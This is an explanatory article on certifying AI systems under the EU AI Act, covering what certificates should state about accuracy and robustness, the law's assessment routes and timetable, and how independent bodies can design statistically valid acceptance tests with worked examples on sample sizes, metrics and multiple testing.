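# What a certified AI system should state about its performance, robustness and transparency, and how an independent body can test it

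## What is an AI certificate, and what does the law require it to say?

A certificate is a written statement by an independent body that a product, service or organisation meets stated requirements. It lets people rely on things they cannot check for themselves, such as the brakes of a lift. An AI certificate covers software that learns from data, such as a program that sorts job applications or matches faces. The requirements may come from a law, a technical standard or a private scheme, and they mostly concern performance, robustness and transparency. Performance is how well the system does its task. Robustness is how well that performance holds when chance or an attacker disturbs the inputs or the conditions. Transparency is how far users can understand the system's outputs and limits.

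The provider of an AI system develops and supplies it, and the deployer uses it. A conformity assessment checks whether the system meets the requirements. In a self-assessment, the provider checks its own product and signs a declaration that it passes. In a third-party assessment, an outside body does the checking, and strictly speaking only this kind of assessment produces a certificate. Self-assessment is cheaper and faster, and it is done by the people who know the system best, but they also have the most to gain from a pass.

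### What a certificate can state

A deployer would learn little from a certificate that contained only the word "passed". For example, a company might sell software that reads job applications and marks those that meet the stated requirements for a post. Testers draw 1,000 applications at random from the kind the software will handle. A panel of recruiters judges each one, and the software agrees with the panel on 920.

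Another random draw would have given a slightly different score, so the certificate can report this result as an estimate of 92% (920/1,000) with a confidence interval. In the simplest formula, the standard error of a proportion *p* measured on *n* cases is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here is √(0.92 × 0.08/1,000), or about 0.0086. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate, from 90.3% to 93.7%.

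The "95%" describes the method. If the testers repeated the exercise many times, each time with a fresh draw of 1,000 applications, the score and its interval would vary, but about 95 of every 100 intervals would contain the true rate, meaning the rate the software would reach over all applications of that kind. The particular interval from 90.3% to 93.7% either contains the true rate or does not, and the testers cannot tell which, so the 95% is not the probability that the true rate lies within it.

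The misses that matter most to a certifier are those in which the whole interval lies above the true rate, because they make the system look better than it is. Suppose the certifier set a minimum performance requirement of 90% before the test and passed any system whose interval lay wholly above it. A system whose true rate was just under 90% would still pass about 3% of the time. A certificate can state the probability of such a false pass.

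A certificate can also state a bound that holds under listed assumptions. For a given image, analysts can sometimes prove that no change within a defined set will alter a classifier's answer. The set might include every change that shifts each pixel's brightness by at most 1%. The proof covers all of those changes, so it involves no sampling error, but it gives no assurance about an image rotated by five degrees, because rotation lies outside the set. Other bounds depend on assumptions about the world. Some methods give, for each case, a set of candidate answers that will contain the true one at least 90% of the time, provided that new cases come from the same source as the data used to calibrate the method. Nobody can fully verify that condition in advance, and a reader who sees the 90% figure without it will overestimate what has been proved.

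Other knowledge can only be expressed in words. If the testers of the hiring software used only typed applications in English, the certificate should state that nobody has measured the software on handwriting or in other languages. This known limit may be the most useful line in the document for a deployer with many scanned handwritten forms.

### What the interval leaves out

A confidence interval accounts for sampling error, which comes from the chance selection of test cases. It does not account for two other errors, which can be larger.

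The labels, which are the answers the testers treat as correct, can contain errors. Suppose the software scored 92% on the test, but the recruiters had decided 5% of the 1,000 applications wrongly. If the software agreed with them on all of those, it was wrong there too, and its real accuracy on the test was 87%. If it disagreed with them on all of those, it was right, and its real accuracy was 97%. That range is about three times as wide as the interval of 90.3% to 93.7%, and a bigger test does not narrow it. With a million applications and the same error rate in the labels, the interval would shrink to about a twentieth of a percentage point on each side of 92%, but the real accuracy could still be anywhere from 87% to 97%.

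The other is a test set that does not resemble the cases the system meets in use. Suppose 30% of the applications a deployer receives are scans, the software is right on only 75% of those, and the test set contained no scans. Accuracy in use would then be 0.7 × 92% + 0.3 × 75%, or about 87%, well below the bottom of the interval. This problem cannot be detected from the test results alone. Detecting it requires a description of the operating domain, meaning the inputs, users and conditions the claim covers, and someone to compare that description with the deployer's own cases.

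### The duties in the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force in August 2024 and places binding requirements on "high-risk" systems. These systems fall into two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, credit and law enforcement. Annex I lists product laws, such as those on medical devices and toys, and an AI system can be high-risk when it is a safety component of a product covered by one of these laws.

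*Article 15* of the AI Act, published on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, sets the rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must design high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of all three and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must declare each system's accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The wording on robustness is looser, requiring systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Providers must also guard against deliberate attacks, including corrupted training data and inputs designed to cause a mistake.

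*Article 13*, in the Commission's edition incorporating the amendments of July 2026, sets out what those instructions must contain. The provider must state the system's intended purpose and the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that has been "tested and validated" and "can be expected" of it. It must also state any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect that level or lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider must include performance for particular groups of people and specifications for the input data only "when appropriate", and technical features that help to explain an output only "where applicable".

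The foreseeable circumstances correspond to the known limits described above, and the accuracy level corresponds to the estimate. But "tested" refers to past results, while "can be expected" is a prediction about cases nobody has seen. Basing that prediction on test results takes a confidence interval and a description of the operating domain. The two articles contain no rule for doing this, and they set no minimum accuracy, confidence level or number of test cases. A provider whose software got 46 of 50 cases right can declare 92%, and so can one whose software got 46,000 of 50,000 right, so a deployer who reads only the declared figure cannot tell them apart. The simple formula gives an interval of roughly 84% to 99% for the small test and 91.8% to 92.2% for the large one.

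There is a fair argument for leaving numerical thresholds out of the AI Act, because it covers hiring software, exam marking and the control of power grids, and no single threshold would suit them all. Recital 74, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the head of the Act, ties the appropriate level of performance to the system's intended purpose and the acknowledged state of the art. Under the same recital, declarations should be free of misleading statements, and the Commission should work with metrology authorities, the bodies responsible for weights and measures, to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. The recital refers to the EU directives on weighing and measuring instruments, which fix the largest error that a shop's scales may show. The AI Act contains no such figure for any system, and encouraging measurement methods does not oblige anyone to use them.

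American guidance is voluntary but more explicit than European law about what should accompany an accuracy figure. The AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US federal agency, recommends that organisations pair accuracy figures with realistic test sets that represent the expected conditions of use, give details of the test method, and report measures of uncertainty. It sets no thresholds either. Once the European high-risk rules apply, however, deployers will have a right to an accuracy figure, and a provider that declares none will be in breach.

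### Which systems need an outside body

Most systems on the Annex III list will never go before an independent assessor. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the relevant paragraph of Article 43, which requires providers to follow an "internal control" procedure for points 2 to 8 of the annex, covering everything on it except biometrics. This procedure does not involve a notified body, which is an outside assessor designated by a national authority. Under internal control, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI* sets out, the provider checks its own quality management system and technical documentation against the Act, then signs a declaration of conformity. The law therefore requires providers of hiring software to declare accuracy figures but not to obtain a certificate.

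Biometric systems are the exception. Their providers may choose between internal control and a notified body if they have applied harmonised standards, the technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If no such standards exist, or the provider has applied them only in part, the provider must use a notified body, according to *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.43*, a summary by the compliance publisher The Art of Service. The notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, following the procedure in the Commission's edition of *Annex VII*. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

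AI inside a regulated product follows the procedure set by that product's law. If that law lets the manufacturer rely on harmonised standards instead of a notified body, the manufacturer keeps that choice when the product contains high-risk AI. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, clarifies this in recital 20. Many readers of the Act had assumed that every such product would need an outside assessor, because an AI component counts as high-risk only if the product law calls for third-party assessment.

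| Type of high-risk system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics, harmonised standards fully applied | The provider or a notified body, at the provider's choice | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, standards missing or only partly applied | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Other Annex III uses, such as employment, education and credit | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
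| Safety components of Annex I products, such as medical devices and toys | Whoever the product law prescribes | 2 August 2028 |

### The timetable

The dates in the table are new. Under the original Act, the Annex III rules would have applied from 2 August 2026 and the product rules from 2 August 2027. The amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the Annex III rules and 2 August 2028 for the product rules. In the amendment's recitals, the European Union included among its reasons delays in preparing standards and in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment.

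According to the law firm Cooley, a provider can keep selling a type and model that was lawfully on the market before the relevant date, as long as its design does not change significantly. Cooley gives a separate deadline of 2 August 2030 for high-risk systems intended for public authorities. Some deployers will therefore still be using high-risk systems without the figures that Article 15 requires providers to declare years after the rules begin to apply.

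Under the amendment, notified bodies that already work under the product laws may, on certain conditions, assess high-risk AI in those products for 18 months from 27 July 2026. This period ends in January 2028, about six months before the product rules apply. Bodies that want to continue will need a designation under the AI Act itself.

### The missing standards

The Act does not define "appropriate", so the word's practical meaning has to come from the harmonised standards. The European Commission explains in its *General FAQ* that a system that complies with a standard cited in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, has a "presumption of conformity". An authority that doubts the system must then prove that it does not conform.

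The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations with a joint committee on AI, to write the standards. Its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) covers ten areas, with accuracy and robustness as separate items. The standards must require providers to "select, declare, and reliably measure and validate" their accuracy metrics and levels. The decision defines accuracy broadly as the capability of a system to perform the task for which it was designed, and treats "statistical accuracy", the share of correct answers, as only one of several possible measures. Where justified, the standards must also include metrics and defined levels for particular types of system, and this is where a numerical threshold is most likely to enter European AI law. The passage on accuracy mentions neither confidence levels nor test sizes,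 though a drafter could reasonably read "reliably measure" as requiring both.

CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline in that decision, 31 August 2025. In October 2025 they announced faster drafting procedures, which CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes as exceptional and temporary. They have since approved one standard, EN 18286, on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) dates the approval to June 2026. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, records that EN 18286 took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, after the Official Journal published Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

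EN 18286 concerns the organisation that makes the system. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), the standard sets requirements for defining, implementing and maintaining a quality management system, and it applies to every sector. A provider can follow the standard, keep excellent records of its testing, and still sell software that is right 70% of the time. The presumption of conformity that the provider earns covers its quality management but not the accuracy of its product.

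Accuracy and robustness belong to another standard, EN 18229. An earlier plan put both in part 2, but accuracy is now part 4 and robustness part 5. Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, listed part 1 as logging, part 2 as transparency and part 3 as human oversight in *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), with all three still in draft by July 2026. The German standards body gives 4 August 2026 as the start of its projects on accuracy and robustness, and its entries for both, under the common title *AI trustworthiness framework*, show planned document numbers but no draft. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page, the accuracy part will not be specific to any sector, so it is more likely to regulate how providers choose and report a metric than to set a pass mark for hiring software. Portail Qualité also lists a framework for conformity assessment and a set of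 evaluation methods for computer vision, both unfinished.

Outsiders have had trouble following the drafting of these standards. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, called on the Commission to make sure the process becomes more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Openness matters here because the drafting committees are working out what "appropriate accuracy" will mean.

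The delay also affects who checks a system. If parts 4 and 5 are not in the Official Journal by December 2027, and the Commission has not issued its own specifications instead, a provider of face recognition will have no complete set of standards to apply, so it will need a notified body to assess its system. But a provider of hiring software will still assess itself, and will have to decide what level of accuracy is appropriate.

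## What must be fixed before a performance figure can be tested?

A tester cannot test a provider's claim that its system is "94% accurate" without knowing which cases the claim covers (the operating domain), how to score the results (the metric), how to pick the test cases (the sampling method) and what score is good enough (the minimum performance requirement). The provider has to fix all four before the test. Otherwise it could look at the results first and then choose the cases, metric and pass mark that favour its system.

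The testing company TÜV AUSTRIA has worked with Johannes Kepler University Linz and a research centre in Hagenberg to build a private certification scheme around these choices. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes the scheme and the mistakes its auditors have found. A certificate from the scheme does not replace a notified body's assessment under the AI Act.

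### The operating domain

The AI Act requires providers to state an intended purpose, but a purpose alone is too vague to test. *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms, 2023) gives the example of a knife for cutting vegetables, developed on some apples, broccoli and ripe watermelons. In use, it cannot cut one variety of apple, squashes crooked cucumbers and mostly fails outside the kitchen. A better specification would define the figure to be tested as the probability that the knife fails on a vegetable during the preparation of a meal in a private household in Europe. That probability would likely differ in a restaurant kitchen.

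Nobody can write a formula for the probability of every input a real system might receive. Nessler and colleagues therefore want the provider to describe in words how someone could, at least in theory, collect one random case at a time.

TÜV AUSTRIA and its partners have turned this idea into a definition with three parts, which Schweighofer and colleagues illustrate with software that looks for scratches in the paint of metal parts:

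- **How the data arise.** The software works on photographs of parts made by one type of machine, at several sites in Austria.
- **Technical conditions for inputs.** These include the permitted sizes and colours of the parts and the resolution of the photographs.
- **The sampling strategy.** This is a recipe for drawing independent test cases, precise enough for another tester to repeat the evaluation.

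A factory manager can use the first two parts to work out whether the software is meant for that factory. Interpreting the score requires knowing the sampling strategy.

Some inputs are clearly outside a system's domain. *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (2024) gives the examples of a photograph taken in complete darkness and a cake recipe typed into a chatbot that troubleshoots internet connections. TÜV AUSTRIA's auditors report less obvious mistakes, such as training and testing a system only on data from Germany, Austria and Switzerland when it is meant for the whole of Europe, or imitating certain operating conditions with image filters instead of collecting real pictures.

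Even a careful description leaves room for interpretation. Suppose the definition for the scratch detector allows photographs taken "in normal factory lighting". One tester includes the night shift, when half the lamps are off, and another leaves it out. If night photographs make up 6% of the total, and the software is right on 60% of them and 95% of the rest, the first tester should expect a score of about 93% and the second a score of 95%. If the requirement is 94%, whether the software passes depends on how the tester interprets "normal factory lighting".

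Schweighofer and colleagues accept that people will always read such a text slightly differently. They therefore use the "average informed user", who is similar to the "average consumer" whose expectations courts use in product liability cases to judge whether a label or instruction is accurate. The true domain is then what reasonably informed users, taken together, understand the text to mean.

This makes it harder for a provider to defend its own private interpretation after a bad result. But the average user is not a real person, so a tester still has to estimate how users would generally understand the text. One way would be to show the text and a set of borderline photographs to several people who know the trade, and ask them which photographs the text covers. Where they disagree, the provider could replace the vague phrase with a measurable limit, such as a minimum light level.

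### The sampling method

Suppose 80% of the parts are blue and 20% are red, and the scratch detector scores 80%. If the testers drew parts at random from everything produced, which is called simple random sampling, the detector could have been right on every blue part and wrong on every red one (0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 0% = 80%). If they drew equal numbers of each colour, perfect results on blue parts would contribute only 50 percentage points. The other 30 would have to come from red parts, so the detector must have been right on at least 60% of those.

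The score from a sample with equal numbers of blue and red parts can still mislead a factory about how well a detector will work in production. A detector that is right on all blue parts and 60% of red ones scores 80% on that sample, and so does one that is right on 60% of blue parts and all red ones. If 80% of the factory's parts are blue, the first detector would be right on 92% of parts in production and the second on only 68%.

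Testers can avoid both problems by drawing equal numbers of each colour, reporting each colour separately, and weighting the results by each colour's share of production. If the software gets 97% of blue parts and 82% of red parts right, the weighted figure is 0.8 × 97% + 0.2 × 82%, or 94%. A factory that paints half its parts red can put its own shares into the formula and expect 89.5%, which it could not do if the certificate gave only the 94%.

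Collecting enough test cases for each combination of relevant characteristics becomes harder as the number of characteristics grows. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) discusses systems that detect melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, where sex, ethnicity, age and diagnosis all matter. Two sexes, six skin types, five age bands and two diagnoses make 120 combinations, so 100 cases of each would take 12,000 cases. Testers who balance each characteristic separately need far fewer, but they may have hardly any cases from a particular combination, such as older women with dark skin, and could miss poor performance there.

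Other sampling methods save effort but depend on assumptions. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) lists several, including systematic sampling, which takes cases at fixed intervals, and clustered sampling, which assumes the domain is much the same throughout. Taking every hundredth part would give a distorted sample if the machine changed the parts' colour on a regular cycle. A tester who inspected all the parts from two factories would learn little about other factories with different lighting.

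### The metric

An accuracy figure counts all errors equally, which is especially misleading when the cases that matter are rare. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite a skin cancer app whose makers claimed 99.8% accuracy. If 20 out of 10,000 people screened have melanoma, a program that always answers "no melanoma" is right 9,980 times, or 99.8%, but misses every cancer. A program that finds 18 of the 20 cancers but raises a false alarm for 6% of the healthy people is only 94% accurate.

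| Metric | What it measures | Always "no melanoma" | Finds 18 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all answers that are right | 99.8% | 94% |
| Sensitivity, or recall | Share of real cancers found | 0% | 90% |
| Specificity | Share of healthy people cleared | 100% | 94% |
| Precision | Share of alarms that are right | No alarms | 3% |

Which of these figures matters most depends on how much harm each error does. A missed melanoma can go untreated, while a false alarm leads to anxiety and an unnecessary examination. The second program catches 18 cancers but raises 599 false alarms, so it is better than the useless one only if a missed cancer is more than about 33 times as bad as a false alarm. Most people would probably say that it is. But, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out, setting any such ratio means assuming that a patient's death can be weighed against the efficiency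 of a health service, which is ethically controversial. In hiring, the two errors harm different people, since a wrongful rejection hurts the applicant and an unsuitable candidate wastes the employer's time.

Precision also depends on how common the condition is. In a clinic where 20% of patients have melanoma, a program with the same sensitivity and specificity would have a precision of 79% instead of 3%. A certificate that gives a precision figure therefore also has to give the percentage of test cases that had the condition.

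Combining several metrics into one score also loses information. A program with 90% sensitivity and 60% precision has an F1 score (the harmonic mean of the two) of 72%. So does a program with 60% sensitivity and 90% precision, which misses four times as many cancers. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues consider separate reporting more informative for deployers and overseers. The AI Act requires providers to justify their metrics in the technical documentation but does not prescribe any.

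### Test cases that leak into training

A test measures how a system handles new cases only if the test cases had no influence on its development. Data leakage, where information about the test cases reaches the training process, makes the score too high.

Schweighofer and colleagues describe a well-known example, a model for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays. Its developers had 112,120 images from 30,805 patients, between three and four per patient. They first split the images at random, using 80% for training and 20% to check the results, so many patients had images in both sets. If a patient had four images and one was in the checking set, the chance that at least one of the others was in the training set was 1 − 0.2³, or more than 99%. The model memorised features of individual patients, which helped it with other images of the same people but would not help with a new patient. When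 the developers later kept each patient's images in the same set, the measured performance fell.

Leaks can also come from data collection or preparation. Schweighofer and colleagues give the example of a model that identifies birds by their calls. If the recordings of one species are compressed and those of another are not, the model may learn to tell the file formats apart and fail when all new recordings arrive in the same format. Auditors also find that some developers scale their data or select its most informative features before setting the test cases aside, so the test cases influence how the training data is prepared.

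Nessler and colleagues want testers to draw the test cases at random after the developers have finished training the model. They reject fixed test sets for certification because, once a pass is worth money, nobody can rule out that information about the set leaks into training. Collecting fresh cases for every test is expensive, but they argue that it is unavoidable for many applications.

### Errors in the reference labels

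Wrong labels can make the measured accuracy too high or too low, as in the earlier hiring example. They also limit how strict a requirement anyone can test. If 2% of the labels are wrong, a perfect system will score 98% and fail a requirement of 99%. A system can score 99% only by repeating some of the labellers' mistakes.

When the important cases are rare, a few wrong labels can badly distort a result. Suppose 10,000 people are screened for melanoma, and the labellers correctly identify all 20 who have it but wrongly label 0.5% of the healthy people as having it. The test set would contain about 50 false melanomas and 20 real ones. A perfect system would flag only the real ones, so its measured sensitivity would be 20/70, or 29%.

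A better reference reduces the problem. For example, laboratory examination of removed tissue is more reliable than a doctor's opinion of a photograph, although doctors will not remove every harmless mole just to test a system. Testers can also have several experts label each case independently and state in the certificate how often the experts disagreed.

Experts who agree can all be making the same mistake. If all the recruiters on a panel undervalue foreign qualifications, hiring software that does the same will score well against their labels. The certificate can then support the claim that the software agrees with recruiters, but not that it finds the best candidates. Sometimes even the provider does not know how the labels were produced. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) point out in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that many providers rely on data collected by third parties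 or on open data with incomplete documentation.

### Who sets the pass mark?

In TÜV AUSTRIA's scheme, minimum performance requirements start from the business case and the provider's legal duties, and a risk analysis then refines them. A statistical test shows whether the system exceeds these requirements by more than chance would explain. Nessler and colleagues want the risk analysis to begin during development. They argue that the likelihood of a failure is usually a given in conventional engineering, but that in machine learning someone has to choose a target for it.

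The argument for leaving that choice to the provider is that the right number depends on how people will use the system. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues reject uniform thresholds for this reason, and compare two uses of a melanoma detector. If it replaces a dermatologist's yearly check-ups of high-risk patients, it should perform better than dermatologists. If it only supports family doctors, a lower level may be enough. Even if humans are the benchmark, someone must still decide whether the system has to match the average doctor or the best one.

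The case for having a public authority set the threshold is that the provider bears the burden of a strict one, while other people suffer from the errors that a lenient one allows. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, argue that the acceptable rate of failure is a value judgement, which an authority should make publicly before anyone tests the system. They compare it to a speed limit, which society sets knowing that some accidents will still happen. They admit that the regulator's judgement is subjective, and that a system could meet a badly chosen requirement and still be unsafe. Aviation's numerical limits on failure, which they also cite, took decades of expert deliberation, and hiring software has no comparable history.

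Bisconti and Galisai propose that general standards define the test methods and that separate profiles for each sector set the numbers. A profile for clinical triage, for example, could require a minimum sensitivity and specificity for a stated range of disease rates. This seems the most convincing answer, because the variety of high-risk uses is a reason not to set one number for all of them, but it doesn't prevent a profile from setting one for a particular use, such as melanoma triage. However, the planned European accuracy standard will not be specific to any sector, so the numbers would have to come from elsewhere.

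Until they do, most providers will set their own pass marks. An independent body can still insist that providers set these marks before the test, justify them, and say which groups of cases must meet them. The scratch detector that was right on 97% of blue parts and 82% of red ones would meet a pass mark of 90% overall, but not one of 90% for each colour.

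## How large a test does a performance figure need?

Suppose the scratch detector has a pass mark of 90% and is right on 94 of 100 parts drawn at random. A detector that is right on exactly 90% of all parts would score 94 or more about 12% of the time, so a certifier who accepted that score would too often certify detectors that do not exceed the requirement. With a larger test, such a detector would be less likely to score 94% or more by chance.

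When conventional software fails a test, programmers can look for the faulty line and fix it. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, points out that engineers cannot do this with a neural network, which will always make some mistakes. One wrong answer is therefore no reason to reject the system. Testers treat each case as a trial with two outcomes, right or wrong, and judge the system by how many cases it gets right.

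### The acceptance test

The certifier starts by assuming that the detector is not good enough, meaning that its true accuracy is 90% or lower. This assumption is called the null hypothesis. The certifier rejects it only if the test results would be very unlikely for such a detector, so passing requires strong evidence that the accuracy is above 90%.

1. Before the test, the certifier fixes the number of cases and the significance level, which is the highest acceptable risk of a false pass. The usual choice is 5%.
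2. The testers draw the cases at random and count the correct answers.
3. They calculate the p-value, the probability that a system with a true accuracy of exactly 90% would get at least that many right. For *k* right answers out of *n*, they add up C(*n*, *i*) × 0.9ⁱ × 0.1ⁿ⁻ⁱ for every *i* from *k* to *n*, where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* cases out of *n*.
4. The system passes if the p-value is no higher than 5%.

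The calculation uses exactly 90% because a system with a lower true accuracy would be even less likely to score so well. Schweighofer and colleagues work through two tests with the same score:

| Correct answers | Score | p-value | One-sided 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94 of 100 | 94% | 0.117 | 88.5% to 100% | Fail |
| 188 of 200 | 94% | 0.032 | 90.4% to 100% | Pass |

Both hypotheses use the symbol for observed accuracy, but the test only makes sense for true accuracy, because no statistics are needed to show that an observed 94 out of 100 is more than 90%.

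The intervals in the table lead to the same decisions as the p-values. A one-sided 95% interval puts the whole 5% risk of error below its lower end, and the system passes if that end is above the requirement. A two-sided 95% interval, like those in the hiring example, puts only 2.5% there, so it extends further down. For 188 out of 200, it runs from about 89.8% to 96.9%, and the detector would fail. A certifier who reports "95% confidence" therefore has to state which kind of interval they used.

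A certifier could also reverse the burden of proof and fail a system only when a test clearly shows that it performs worse than stated. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the US standards institute's statistics handbook, gives the example of a manager who wants to stop a production line only when the share of defective products has clearly risen above 10%. That is reasonable for a line that has been running well. But if a certifier used the same rule, a detector with a stated accuracy of 90% would pass after getting only 85 of 100 parts right, because a detector that really is 90% accurate would score 85 or lower about 7% of the time. Providers would also have a reason to test as little as possible, since a small test rarely proves that a system is bad.

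### False passes and wrongly failed systems

The certifier can wrongly pass a system that falls short or wrongly fail one that is good enough. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), calls the chance of the first mistake the consumer's risk and the chance of the second the producer's risk. A factory that buys a falsely certified detector ships scratched parts, while the provider of a wrongly failed one loses sales or pays for another test. With hiring software, a false pass hurts applicants most, though they are not the customers.

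For a given number of cases, lowering the risk of a false pass raises the risk of a false fail. To keep the risk of a false pass below 5% with 100 cases, the certifier has to require 96 right answers. A detector with a true accuracy of 94% reaches that score only 28% of the time. With 200 cases and the same 5% limit, it needs 188 right answers and passes 58% of the time.

A failed test is therefore weak evidence that a system is bad. *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), guidance from the US medicines regulator, the FDA, gives the same warning about drug trials, which can fail to show an effect simply because they have too few patients. If a system scores 94 out of 100, the certifier should write that the test did not show an accuracy above 90%, rather than that the accuracy is below 90%.

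Schweighofer and colleagues would base the significance level for critical requirements on the risk that the developers are willing to bear. As with the pass mark, though, other people bear most of the risk of a false pass. The OIML guide treats acceptance limits as business or policy decisions that depend on the consequences of a mistake. For a high-risk system, it makes sense for the body that sets the pass mark to set the permitted risk of a false pass too.

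The share of certified systems that are bad can differ from that risk, because it also depends on how many of the systems tested are weak. Suppose 200 detectors come for testing, 100 with a true accuracy of 90% and 100 with 94%, and the test passes 5% of the weaker ones and 80% of the better ones. The certifier issues 85 certificates, and 5 of them, or 6%, go to weaker detectors. If 180 of the 200 detectors were weak, the same test would lead to 25 certificates, 9 of them, or 36%, for weaker detectors, so a certificate would be a much less reliable sign of the higher accuracy.

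### Planning the number of cases

The certifier can keep both risks low by using enough cases. NIST gives a formula for the number needed. With a 5% risk of a false pass and an 80% chance that a good system passes, it is

*n* = [(1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²

where *p*₀ is the requirement and *p*₁ is the system's true accuracy. The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution, which has 5% of its area above 1.645 and 20% above 0.842. For a requirement of 0.90 and a true accuracy of 0.94, the top of the fraction is 1.645 × 0.3 + 0.842 × 0.237, or about 0.693. Dividing by 0.04 and squaring gives about 300 cases.

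| True accuracy | Cases needed for a requirement of 90% | Lowest score that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 120 | 95% |
| 94% | 300 | 93% |
| 92% | 1,300 | 91.4% |
| 91% | 5,400 | 90.7% |

Halving the margin between the true accuracy and the requirement roughly quadruples the number of cases. NIST also describes a small correction, which adds 1/(*p*₁ − *p*₀) cases because the formula replaces whole-number counts with a smooth curve. This adds 25 cases for a true accuracy of 94% and 50 for 92%. Testers need a different calculation for requirements such as 99.999%, where they may see no failures.

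Nobody knows the true accuracy in advance, so the provider has to estimate it from development data. A provider that expects 94% and pays for 300 cases will probably fail if the true accuracy is 92%. Test cases with reliable labels are expensive, so a provider may want to start with 100 and add more until the system passes. This raises the total risk of a false pass above 5%, because each look at the results gives a weak system another chance to pass by luck. The certifier can allow early looks only if the test plan includes them and sets a stricter threshold for each.

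Repeated attempts also raise the chance of a false pass. Suppose a provider submits a detector with a true accuracy of 90% for five separate tests, each with a 5% risk of a false pass. The chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. A certificate should therefore state how many times the system has been tested against the requirement, including failed attempts.

### When every requirement must be met

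High-risk systems usually have several requirements. A melanoma detector, for example, might need both sensitivity and specificity above 90%. Under the standard approach for diagnostic studies, a study succeeds only if it shows that both figures exceed their thresholds (Westphal, Zapf and Brannath, 2019, *A multiple testing framework for diagnostic accuracy studies with co-primary endpoints*).

Under such a rule, the certifier can test each requirement at 5% without correction. Suppose a detector falls short on one of ten requirements. It could get a certificate only by passing that requirement's test by luck, which happens at most 5% of the time. Having to pass the other nine tests cannot raise that chance. The FDA applies the same reasoning to drugs that must show an effect on every main outcome.

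Requiring a system to pass several tests makes a good system more likely to fail. If a detector has an 80% chance of passing each of two independent tests, it has only a 64% chance of passing both. With ten tests, the chance is 11%. The FDA refuses to let companies compensate by raising the significance level to 6% or 7%, because that would weaken the evidence for each outcome. Companies can use more cases instead. To have an 80% chance of passing both of two tests, a detector needs about a 90% chance of passing each, which takes about 390 cases instead of 300. With ten tests, it needs almost a 98% chance of passing each, which takes about 590.

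Some requirements can be tested only on certain cases. Sensitivity depends only on patients who have melanoma, so testing it needs 300 patients with melanoma, not 300 patients overall. At the earlier rate of 20 melanomas per 10,000 people screened, a simple random sample would have to contain about 150,000 people. Testers can instead sample patients with and without melanoma separately, but they must then draw from all melanomas, including early and unclear ones. Westphal and colleagues list comparing severe cases with healthy people as a known source of overly good results.

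### When each claim stands alone

A certificate may instead list only the claims for which a system passed the test, such as the types of metal part on which the scratch detector is more than 90% accurate. A factory that makes only one type will rely on that line alone. If the provider tests ten types, and the true accuracy is exactly 90% on all of them, each test has a 5% chance of producing a false claim. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false claim is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

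The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted risk by the number of tests. Each of the ten claims must then pass at 0.5%, which lowers the chance of any false claim to 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or just under 5%. If the true accuracy is 94%, the number of cases needed per type rises from 300 to about 590.

The Holm procedure, which the FDA guidance also covers, gives the same protection as Bonferroni and never accepts fewer claims. Testers rank the p-values from smallest to largest. They compare the smallest with 5% divided by the number of claims, the next with 5% divided by one less than that number, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that is too large. Suppose three claims have p-values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04. Bonferroni compares all of them with 0.0167 and accepts only the first. Holm compares them with 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05 respectively, and accepts all three.

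Schweighofer and colleagues want the permitted risk to cover all of a system's minimum performance requirements together. Tests of separate claims need a correction to achieve this. But if failing any one test blocks the certificate, the uncorrected tests already keep the overall risk within the permitted level, and a Bonferroni correction would only make good systems fail more often.

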